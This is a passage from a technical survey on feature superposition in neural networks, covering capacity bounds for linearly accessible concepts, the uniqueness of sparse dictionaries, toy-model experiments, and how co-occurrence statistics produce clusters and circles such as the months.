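Arranging directions more carefully than at random can remove the few large cosines, but it hardly lowers the typical one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a classical bound by Welch that follows from the m × m matrix of all inner products between m unit vectors in d dimensions. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues sum to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least m²/d and reaches that minimum when d eigenvalues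 are equal and the rest are zero. Subtracting the diagonal entries leaves at least m²/d − m for the squared cosines between different vectors. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.01559, compared with 0.01563 for random directions.

Even small cosines matter because they add up. Suppose 100 of the million concepts are active at unit strength, and each concept's own direction serves as its probe vector. Each reading then includes about 100 cosines with other concepts, each with a random sign and a spread of 1/64, so the interference has a spread of √100/64, or about 0.16. An active concept contributes a signal of 1 to its own reading. Across a million readings, if anything above 0.5 counts as "active", about 690 inactive concepts pass, seven times the number that are truly active. Raising the threshold to 0.76 lets through fewer than one inactive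 concept on average but misses about six of the 100 active ones.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Papers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to explain why so many concepts fit in one space. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that for any N points, there is a linear map into d dimensions that changes each pairwise distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided d is at least a constant times (ln N)/ε². The required d does not depend on how many dimensions the points started with. The classical proof projects the points onto a random subspace and uses concentration of measure to bound the change in each pairwise distance.

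The lemma does imply that many nearly orthogonal directions exist. Take a million orthogonal unit vectors in a million dimensions and add the origin as one more point. The map keeps the vectors' lengths near 1 and the distances between them near √2, so by the cosine rule their images are nearly perpendicular.

However, the lemma covers only the points on the list, which doesn't include the sums of directions that represent several active concepts. Shi and colleagues use the example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, which is as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. These directions add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish an activation with all three concepts equally active from one with none.

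One could extend the lemma to sums by including every combination of k active concepts in the list. The logarithm of the number of combinations is about k ln(m/k), so the required width becomes of order k log(m/k).

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The same expression appears in the answer to the more practical question of how many dimensions a layer needs for a later layer to recover the concepts. Garg and colleagues consider m concepts with values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are active in any text. They write a linearly represented activation as Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the concept directions and z lists the concepts' values. Linear accessibility then requires every probe vector bᵢ to give a reading within ε of zᵢ, for every combination of at most k active concepts. Earlier work often treated linear representation and linear accessibility as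 equivalent.

A non-linear decoder can use compressed sensing, the recovery of a long vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of linear measurements. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed around 2006 that, with a suitable random A, a width of order k log(m/k) suffices to recover z exactly. When there are more concepts than dimensions, infinitely many lists of values produce the same activation. The decoder returns the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favours lists with few nonzero entries. It has to solve this optimisation problem again for every activation, so a fixed set of inner products cannot replace it.

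For decoders that use only inner products, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log m is sufficient and one of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, where m is the number of concepts and k is the number active at once. At a fixed k, both bounds grow only with the logarithm of m, so a layer can still make exponentially many concepts accessible. The required width grows much faster with k. Ten times as many active concepts need roughly ten times the width with a non-linear decoder, but closer to a hundred times with a linear one.

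Linear access takes more dimensions than storing the information would, because each concept must be readable separately with a single inner product. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 concepts out of a million, so recording one choice takes about 1,470 bits, which would fit into 92 coordinates of 16 bits each.

### How the proofs work

The proof that k² log m suffices uses the coin-toss directions and takes each concept's direction as its probe vector. If no cosine exceeds μ, then k active concepts can shift a reading by at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error within ε, and the formula for random directions then gives a width of order (k²/ε²) log m.

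It is harder to prove that no design can do much better, because well-chosen probe vectors might avoid the interference. Garg and colleagues study the m × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of bᵢ and aⱼ, which is the response of concept i's probe to concept j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d because all the vectors lie in d dimensions. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries below η elsewhere has rank at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)). Therefore, if d is too small, every group of m/(4k+1) concepts must contain a pair in which one concept shifts the other's reading by more than ε/k.

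The concepts can be drawn as dots, with a line between any two that interfere this strongly. Every group of m/(4k+1) dots contains at least one line. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are so many lines that some probe must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these responses have the same sign. A text in which exactly k of those concepts are active at full strength therefore produces an error above ε, which contradicts linear accessibility.

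Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe, as a neuron does, doesn't change how the bound scales. These functions preserve the order of the readings, so if a neuron's output separates texts with a concept from texts without it, a cut-off on the plain inner product does too. A neuron can still make individual values more accurate. Shi and colleagues place two concepts in opposite directions on a single line, where the best linear reading explains only half the variance of each concept. A neuron that sets negative readings to zero explains nearly all of it when the concepts are rare.

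### Correlated directions and the meaning of a cosine

Linear accessibility constrains the inner products between probe vectors and other concepts' directions, but not directly the angles between the concept directions. Garg and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves. They take nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, c_m and two more, a\* and b\*, that are nearly orthogonal to these and to each other, and set

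aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*.

With λ = 3, any two concept directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probe vectors. A concept's direction and its own probe vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. The readings are still accurate because each probe vector is nearly orthogonal to the part that all the concept directions share. In the proof, this arrangement increases the width by a factor of (1 + λ)⁴, or 256. Most of that increase is avoidable, because reserving one dimension for a\* and another for b\* makes both exactly orthogonal to everything else. The readings are then as accurate as with the cᵢ alone.

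A researcher who compared these concept directions by their cosines would conclude that all the concepts are closely related, even if they have nothing in common. Subtracting the average direction would reveal the mistake, but not if we instead divide the concepts into arbitrary groups, reserve one dimension for each group, and add three units of that dimension to every concept direction in the group. The vectors cᵢ still work exactly as well as probes, but the cosines between concept directions are about 0.9 within groups and about 0 between them, so unrelated concepts appear to form tight clusters. A high cosine between two concept directions therefore doesn't prove that the concepts are related or that a probe for one will respond to the other. Experiments are needed to determine whether cosines track relatedness in trained models.

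The construction requires long vectors. If all directions and probe vectors have length 1, then as the error approaches zero, each concept's direction and probe vector converge, and different concepts become orthogonal. Garg and colleagues also bound the cosines for other lengths, and the bound loosens quickly as the allowed length grows. With an error of 0.01, it permits cosines of up to 0.15 between concept directions at length 1, and up to 0.59 if lengths can reach 1.1.

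They apply the same distinction to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry has encoder weights, which detect it in an activation, and decoder weights, which add it back. Researchers have found that the two often differ and have wondered which is the concept's true direction. The encoder weights correspond to a probe vector and the decoder weights to a concept direction, so they need not be equal.

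### Every combination or a typical one

The factor k² comes from requiring accuracy for every combination of k concepts, including the worst. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, relaxes this requirement. Vompa fixes one set of k active concepts, draws all the concept directions at random, and bounds the probability that any of the m readings is wrong by ε or more. Without noise, this probability is at most δ if

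d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

When the interfering terms have random signs, a width of order k log m is enough, even for a linear decoder. In the worst case, all k terms have the same sign and their sum grows like k. Random signs make the terms partly cancel, so their sum grows like √k. Because interference shrinks only with the square root of the width, the required width grows with the square of the sum, which is k² in the worst case and k with random signs.

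The difference is large in practice. For a million concepts, an error below 0.5 and a 99% chance that the random directions work, the constants in the two proofs give these widths:

| Guarantee | 10 active concepts | 100 active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations (Garg and colleagues) | 25,800 | 2.6 million |
| One fixed combination (Vompa) | 1,530 | 15,300 |

The figure of 2.6 million dimensions is too high to be useful, since a million would be enough to give every concept its own orthogonal direction. Garg and colleagues' lower bound does not apply here either, because it requires m to exceed 5k³/ε², which is 20 million for 100 active concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, if the largest cosine between any two directions is 0.12, readings are guaranteed to be within 0.5 of their true values for any 4 active concepts, whereas Vompa's formula allows 26.

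Vompa also simulated random dictionaries of up to 4,096 concepts in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each setting. A bell-curve approximation closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare. These simulations test the formula for random directions, but the directions in trained models may not be random.

A language model has to handle many texts with one set of directions. If these directions were random, Vompa's result would imply that on average at most 1% of combinations of concepts fail, which could be acceptable. However, the proof assumes that the directions are independent of which concepts are active, and training probably violates this assumption. The concepts in a text are not a random combination. "Christmas" and "December", for example, often occur together, and if training has given them similar directions, each will regularly raise the reading of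 the other. This can help when both are present but mislead in a text about Christmas in July. Neither theorem accounts for which concepts occur together, which a realistic guarantee would have to do.

Both results also depend on sparsity. If all one million concepts varied independently in every text, the best linear decoder in 4,096 dimensions would leave at least 99.6% of their total variance unexplained, by a bound from Shi and colleagues.

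A model might not be limited to linear decoding, however. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers, the architecture of most language models, can implement iterative non-linear decoding. Several layers might therefore recover concepts that are too densely packed for any single probe vector to detect, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

### Separating single latents and whole categories

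Linear separation is also possible for latents that share no concept. In the plane, a straight line can separate one point from the rest of a cloud only if that point lies on the cloud's outer edge. In high dimensions, nearly every point of a random sample lies on the edge. Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin proved a stochastic separation theorem in 2017. If the dimension is high enough, a hyperplane separates any chosen point from all the others with high probability. Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, describes their result for distributions with independent, symmetric coordinates, and a 2021 extension by Grechuk and colleagues to mixtures and clustered data.

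For standard Gaussian samples, the latent itself can serve as the probe vector. In 4,096 dimensions, its inner product with itself is about 4,096, while its inner product with any other sample is about 0, with a standard deviation of 64. Even among 10³⁰⁰ samples, the probability that any sample has a larger inner product with another sample than with itself is below 10⁻¹⁶. Gorban and colleagues use such separations to correct individual errors of an AI system without disturbing its other outputs. A probe that responds to one activation and no others need not correspond to a concept, because, by the theorem, almost any activation has such a probe.

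Zhang's own theorem concerns two whole categories, such as images of cats and images of dogs, whose latents lie near low-dimensional curved surfaces. Zhang models each category as a random vector with independent coordinates, whose total variance stays below a fixed limit as the dimension grows. The conclusion is that if the categories have different means, any direction not orthogonal to the line between the means will separate them with high probability once the dimension is large enough. Zhang argues that in d dimensions a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the total variance, so each category's projection shrinks to a narrow band around its mean.

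The theorem needs a further condition, because projecting onto a random direction shrinks both the width of the bands and the gap between the means at the same rate. Suppose both categories vary only in the first coordinate, with variance 1, and their means are 0.1 apart in that coordinate. This example meets all of Zhang's conditions, but in any number of dimensions, a latent from the category with the higher mean projects further along the chosen direction than a latent from the other category only 53% of the time. The conclusion is correct if the gap along the chosen direction stays fixed while the spread along it shrinks, as happens when a limited variance is divided evenly among more and more coordinates.

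### When a dictionary of concepts is unique

The capacity theorems take the list of concepts as given. But different dictionaries of directions might produce the same activations, in which case the model's "real" concepts would be partly a matter of choice. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which this cannot happen.

Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, with non-negative weights, and that clearly different sets of weights always give clearly different activations. They also assume that, for every set of K concepts, some texts activate only those concepts, in sufficiently varied proportions. Any other dictionary that meets the same standard and reproduces every activation exactly then needs at least K entries for some text. If it has fewer than M entries, it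 needs at least 2K of them for some text. If it has M entries and never needs more than K for a text, it is the same dictionary, possibly in a different order. They call the entries of the original dictionary atomic features.

In a vocabulary, for example, a single word for "tree by a sidewalk" is efficient if the two always appear together, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, the merged one and another meaning "no sidewalk". The proof links each original direction to the directions that reconstruct it in the rival dictionary. If the rival uses fewer than 2K entries per text, Hall's theorem on matchings gives each original direction a different partner in the rival, so the rival has at least as many entries as the original.

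Richness is a very strong assumption. With a million concepts and K = 100, it requires texts for all 10⁴⁴² combinations, including those that make no sense. It also fails whenever one concept implies another. Every text about dogs is about animals, so a dictionary can replace the direction a_dog with a_dog − λa_animal and compensate by increasing the "animal" value in texts about dogs. The activations stay the same, and both concepts are active in the same texts. If the original directions were orthogonal, λ = 1 changes their cosine from 0 to −0.71. So the activations do not determine the angle between a general concept and a more specific one, which is another reason to be careful when inferring relatedness from cosines.

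A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature. Under conditions on how the concepts co-occur, a dictionary of m entries with near-minimum error must contain every feature that is frequent enough relative to the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common. If frequency falls as 1/rank^α, with α above 1, the theorem guarantees on the order of m^(1−1/α) features or more. For 131,072 entries, ignoring constants, this is about 360 when α = 2 but only about 3 when α = 1.1. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, so the bound is probably far from tight.

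The principle predicts that larger dictionaries will keep many of the directions found by smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn each text into a single vector. They trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Principal components, the axes along which data vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases.

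Cosines of 0.7 are far too large to arise by chance in thousands of dimensions, so frequent directions do recur. But any prominent regularity in the texts could produce recurring directions, even if not every activation is an exact sum of atomic features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that such features exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that one might even take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

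### Available room and used room

The capacity theorems prove that suitable directions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Garg and colleagues, for example, generate the directions by coin tosses. The bounds above would hold whether a model with 4,096 dimensions represented a million concepts or only five thousand.

A model may run out of weights or neurons before it runs out of directions. It needs weights to compute each concept before it can represent it. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that combine yes-or-no concepts in pairs, such as "is in French and mentions a cat". If a network of width d, with fixed depth and numerical precision, can be adjusted to compute any list of such pairs, the list can contain at most on the order of d²/log d pairs. For d = 4,096 this expression is about 2 million, while the number of concepts that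 the network can represent grows exponentially with d. Garg and colleagues point out that the layer receiving the activation is also limited, because it computes only one inner product per neuron, however many concepts are accessible.

A concept can be readable from a model even if the model doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that suitable random single-layer networks make every pairwise combination of their input concepts readable with inner products. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. A probe for "is in French and mentions a cat" could therefore succeed on an untrained network.

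## Experiments on small networks with known concepts

Researchers can't easily tell how training arranges concepts in a large language model. Nobody has a list of the model's true concepts, so researchers estimate the directions with methods that may impose a structure of their own. They therefore also train small networks on data built from a known list of concepts. In these networks, each concept's direction is a column of a weight matrix, so they can compute the angles between directions exactly.

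### Why unrelated concepts form pairs and polygons

Most of this work starts from the network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues gave it a list f of m concept values as input. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. The network multiplies f by a matrix W to get an activation with only d coordinates, and then tries to recover f from that activation:

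f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column wᵢ of W is the direction of concept i. The decoder reuses the same matrix, so wᵢ is also the concept's probe vector. The vector b adds a constant bias to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative readings with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between f̂ and f, with a larger weight on concepts that the experimenter marks as important.

Without the ReLU, the network gives the d most important concepts orthogonal directions and drops the others. Its loss behaves like

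Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i. The first sum falls as more concepts get a direction of length 1, and the second rises as directions overlap. In a linear network, representing more concepts than there are dimensions never reduces the total.

Adding the ReLU changes this result only if the concepts are sparse. With five concepts of decreasing importance in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network again kept two concepts and dropped three. When each concept was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two antipodal pairs (pairs of opposite directions). At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

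When inputs are very sparse, two concepts are rarely active at once. If only concept i is active, the reading for another concept j is proportional to wᵢ·wⱼ, apart from the bias, and the ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. Two concepts whose directions are more than 90 degrees apart therefore cause no error in each other's readings unless both are active.

In the smallest case, two yes-or-no concepts share a single line by pointing in opposite directions, and each is present with probability p. The network reads both correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel out and each reading is wrong by 1. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². Giving the line to one concept and always reading the other as absent gives an expected squared error of p. Shi and colleagues conclude that sharing is better whenever p is below one half. For concepts present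 in 1% of inputs, sharing cuts the error by a factor of fifty. If the network outputs the second concept's average instead of always reading it as absent, the threshold is one third.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks on 400 equally important concepts in 30 dimensions. They calculated what share of a dimension each concept occupied:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A concept orthogonal to all the others has a share of 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has a share of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The average number of dimensions per concept stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsities. The shares of individual concepts clustered at a few fractions, each matching a particular shape.

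| Arrangement | Concepts | Dimensions | Share of a dimension | Cosines between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | some positive, some negative |

The plateau at one half probably arises because at most 2d nonzero vectors fit in d dimensions without any two having a positive inner product. Antipodal pairs along d orthogonal axes reach that limit. In any denser packing, such as the pentagon, some pairs have positive cosines. The ReLU alone does not remove the resulting interference, so the network uses a negative bias to remove it when it is small. The bias also lowers the true readings, so the directions grow slightly longer to compensate.

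In 30 dimensions, the network arranged the concepts in several small shapes rather than one large one. The shapes lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces. For example, a triangle could lie in one plane and an antipodal pair on a line perpendicular to it. Concepts in different subspaces do not interfere with each other, which limits how many errors can add up when several concepts are active.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were at least partly peculiar to their network, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues describe a variant by Scherlis and co-authors (2022) with a quadratic objective, which favours one large block of overlapping directions where the ReLU network forms small polytopes. There, independent concepts with mean 0 share dimensions only if the average of their fourth power is more than three times the square of their variance. A concept that is +1 or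 −1 equally often and otherwise zero meets this condition if it is active less than a third of the time. Sparse concepts therefore share dimensions in both networks, but the pentagons and antiprisms depend on the objective. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the original experiments also used unlimited fresh data, so the network was not trained repeatedly on the same few examples.

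When concepts are independent and equally important, their positions are meaningless. The data doesn't distinguish one concept from another, so the random initial weights determine which two end up opposite each other.

Elhage and colleagues also tested related concepts. Two concepts that were always active together had orthogonal directions if there was room. With three such pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair lay side by side, and they merged into a single direction when the concepts became less sparse. Concepts that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions. In a larger network with two sets of ten related concepts in ten dimensions, each set formed a nearly orthogonal basis, and directions from different sets overlapped. These results suggest that related concepts should be spread out if there is room. In large language models, however, related concepts often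 lie close together.

### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that the earlier experiments missed a second way of using a crowded space. They write the reading for concept i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ).

The first term is the signal from the concept, and the sum is the interference from all the other concepts. If concepts are independent, the interference carries no information about fᵢ. But if concept j usually appears with concept i, a positive wᵢ·wⱼ raises the reading mostly when concept i is present.

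For example, a network without the ReLU and the bias can represent the twelve months as directions spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each with a squared length of 1/6. The input might be a wave over the year, in which each month's value, relative to the average, is the cosine of its angular distance from January. Each month's own signal then supplies one sixth of its correct value, and interference from the other eleven months supplies the remaining five sixths. If the input contains only January, however, the output is 0.17 for January and 0.14 for both December and February, which indicates the season but barely distinguishes the month.

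A linear network learns this arrangement because the best linear reconstruction is a projection onto the d principal components of the data. If all the variance lies within d dimensions, the projection is exact and the interference equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is proportional to the correct value, fᵢ. Text comes close to this condition because a modest number of topics accounts for much of the variation in which words occur together.

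In the related pairs that Elhage and colleagues used, the two concepts were always active together but took independent values. The difference between those values made up an eighth of the pair's total mean square. Merging the two concepts into one direction loses that difference, so orthogonal directions are better when there are enough dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on twelve artificial concepts placed around a circle. For each example, they picked a random point on the circle and made concepts closer to that point more likely to be present. They then trained networks of different widths, with and without the ReLU. With fewer than six dimensions, both kinds of network arranged the twelve directions in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU networks arranged them in antipodal pairs, while the linear ones kept the circle. With twelve dimensions, every concept had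 its own orthogonal direction.

The switch came at six dimensions, just enough to arrange all twelve concepts in six antipodal pairs. The data stayed the same, but neighbouring concepts are 30 degrees apart when evenly spaced on a circle in two dimensions and 90 degrees apart at full width. In this network, the angle between two concepts therefore reflects both how often they occur together and how many dimensions are available.

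### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

The same network can be trained on real text if words stand in for concepts. Prieto and colleagues call this setup bag-of-words superposition. They divided WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. For each chunk they recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words occurred in it, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. They trained the ReLU network on about 1.6 million of these lists.

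With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they became distinct again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. They judged this from UMAP plots, which place neighbouring points close together on a plane. Two other plotting methods also showed clusters, but plots don't measure how much weaker the clusters were at 800 dimensions.

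Weight decay favours clusters because overlapping directions can be shorter. It penalises the sum of the squared lengths of all the directions wᵢ. A network that filters out interference needs directions of length about 1, so this sum is roughly the number of concepts it represents. For a network that instead projects onto d dimensions, the sum is exactly d. For the twelve months, the sum is 2 on the circle but 12 as antipodal pairs or orthogonal directions. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, it would be 800 with projection and 10,000 with filtering.

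The second comparison exaggerates the advantage because a network that filters interference can use less weight by dropping rare words. The projection is accurate only as far as the 800 patterns capture the text. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain mathematically when each solution does better.

In practice the network used both linear and nonlinear codes. A word counted as recovered if the decoder explained at least half of its variance. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 could be recovered only with a ReLU, and the other 5,405 presumably could not be recovered even then.

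Both mechanisms help the network recover the word "Beatles". When it was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost nothing, but in real chunks of text it explained more than half of the word's variance. The same was true of the band members' surnames. In 81% of the test chunks containing "Beatles", the other words helped the network recover it. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false alarms in similar chunks that didn't contain the word.

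"Christmas" is frequent enough to get a reading of 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" push the reading closer to 1. If a chunk mentions all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel, as they would on the circle. The drawback is that "Christmas" gets a weak reading in unusual texts that lack the words it usually appears with.

Words that the network recovered badly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, still lay in the right clusters. A concept's position near related concepts is therefore weak evidence that the network can distinguish it from them. The network may encode that a text is about astronomy but encode little about which astronomical term it contains.

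How strongly a group of words clusters also depends on how often those words occur. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals while increasing the width. At small widths both groups lay in order. As the width grew, the months became orthogonal first, while the rarer numerals kept their ordered arrangement, so a single latent space can hold both spread-out and tightly packed groups. Chunk length also matters, because longer chunks contain more related words and fewer principal components account for most of the variance.

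### Two ways to get a circle

Prieto and colleagues plotted the directions for the twelve months in a network with 1,000 dimensions, using the two main axes of variation among them, and the months formed a circle. The months follow the same circular pattern in the text, where January appears more often with December and February than with August. A linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. Each month is a separate yes-or-no concept in this network, and the circle shows how their directions are arranged. Points between January and February on the circle need not represent anything. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B behave like seven separate states.

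Some circles cannot come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no number occurred with another more often than chance, yet the embeddings formed circles. A second network learned which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. Its embeddings of the 1,000 largest cities contained a map of their locations. A linear probe trained on some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the other cities' coordinates.

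They distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a word occurs. A value-coding feature is a number that a probe vector can extract, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. In the city network, plotting two such numbers against each other produces a map because the network calculates with coordinates.

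To check this, Prieto and colleagues replaced parts of the embeddings with their averages. They found that both networks depend mostly on the value-coding directions.

| Accuracy | City directions | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Prieto and colleagues propose to tell the two cases apart by checking whether a structure matches the co-occurrence in the data. This works for the city network, where there is no co-occurrence to match. It doesn't work for months in a large language model, because months co-occur in a cycle and the model also has to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. A match with the text would not show whether the model uses the circle for arithmetic. Testing that would require removing the circle and seeing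 whether the answers get worse.

### From co-occurrence counts to predicted positions

Other studies from 2026 derive the circle of months from word counts alone, in models even simpler than the network of Prieto and colleagues. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

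Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's embedding.

Suppose the entry for two months in a co-occurrence matrix depends only on how many months apart they are. The matrix's eigenvectors are then waves around the year, in sine and cosine pairs. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, and its sine and cosine place the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. For a sequence of years, which has a beginning and an end, the same argument gives an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

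They then removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle survived at moderate embedding widths. Many other words also vary with the season, and each month still occurs with its usual seasonal words. Together, those words sustain the slow wave, so deleting the entries for pairs of months barely changes it. A very wide embedding would reproduce every entry of the matrix, including the altered ones, whereas a narrower one retains only the patterns that many words share. The circle therefore does not require the months to occur with one another, which refines the explanation by Prieto and colleagues.

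*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the distance between two months explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The months' embeddings matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.96. The comparison rotates each predicted plane to fit the embeddings, which raises the score even for a wrong prediction, so Storan and colleagues repeated it with the month names shuffled. The average fell to 0.35, so rotation alone does not explain the match.

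They also counted chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Musicians can shift a chord up or down, or swap major for minor by inversion, and these symmetries explained 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence of the 24 major and minor chords. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98. The match was 0.91 for ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, but that prediction used the inner products between ChordBERT's own activations instead of Bach's chord counts. The ChordBERT result therefore confirms that the activations have the expected symmetry, but not that the symmetry came from the music.

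### From small networks to large models

Together, these experiments are good evidence that co-occurrence alone can produce clusters and circles. It is less certain that it does so in a large language model, partly because words are an imperfect substitute for concepts. The network of Prieto and colleagues receives its 10,000 concepts directly as input and stores them in a single layer, whereas a language model has to compute a concept such as "is in French" from many words. Nobody can count how often a language model's unknown concepts occur together.

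Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer on WikiText-103, a step towards a realistic model. It had 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of 16,000 words, and both the clusters and the circle of months appeared. But it was still trained to recover words, by reporting which ones had occurred so far, rather than to predict the next one. When they repeated the main experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, they again found clusters, and a circle for the days of the week. So the results do not depend on Wikipedia, but no one has yet shown that they hold for a different task.

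Because the decoder reuses W, each concept's direction is also its probe vector, so two concepts with a high cosine must interfere. The network can then benefit from co-occurrence only by bringing related directions together. A language model can learn directions and probe vectors separately, and Garg and colleagues proved that a high cosine need not cause interference in that case. Prieto and colleagues list networks with separate encoder and decoder weights as future work.

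Small image generators offer less evidence about where training places concepts. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on pictures of circles whose size and colour they controlled. The models saw large red, large blue and small red circles, and then had to draw small blue ones. They learned to vary colour sooner when the two colours differed more, and to vary size sooner when the two sizes differed more. Changes to the latents could produce the right picture earlier in training than the ordinary instruction did. These results concern the order in which a model learns concepts. The experiment did not test where training would have put size and colour, because the input already supplied them as separate numbers.

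The effect of width is the hardest result to apply to large models. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, clusters were distinct at 50 words per dimension and weaker at 12.5. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 18 embedding vectors per dimension, but it could represent far more concepts than it has tokens. The two theories also differ on whether the circle remains when there are plenty of dimensions. An autoencoder with as many dimensions as words can copy its input perfectly, so its directions become orthogonal and the circle disappears. A word embedding with plenty of dimensions reproduces the co-occurrence matrix, and the circle remains because it is part of that matrix.

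Predicting the next word seems closer to the second case, since a good prediction depends on which words go together. That view fits the circles of days and months that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B, whose layers have thousands of dimensions. The circles would also fit the first case if the model represents so many concepts that even thousands of dimensions are a tight bottleneck.

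## Inspection by projections, neighbours and dimension estimates

In the small networks built for experiments, each concept's direction is a column of a known matrix. No such matrix is known for a trained language model, so researchers record its activations for many texts and infer the arrangement of concepts from the resulting table, which has thousands of rows and thousands of columns. The simplest methods require neither labels nor further access to the model. They plot the latents on a page, list each latent's nearest neighbours, or estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the data. High dimension distorts each method's results differently, so researchers can often use one method to check another.

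### Principal component analysis

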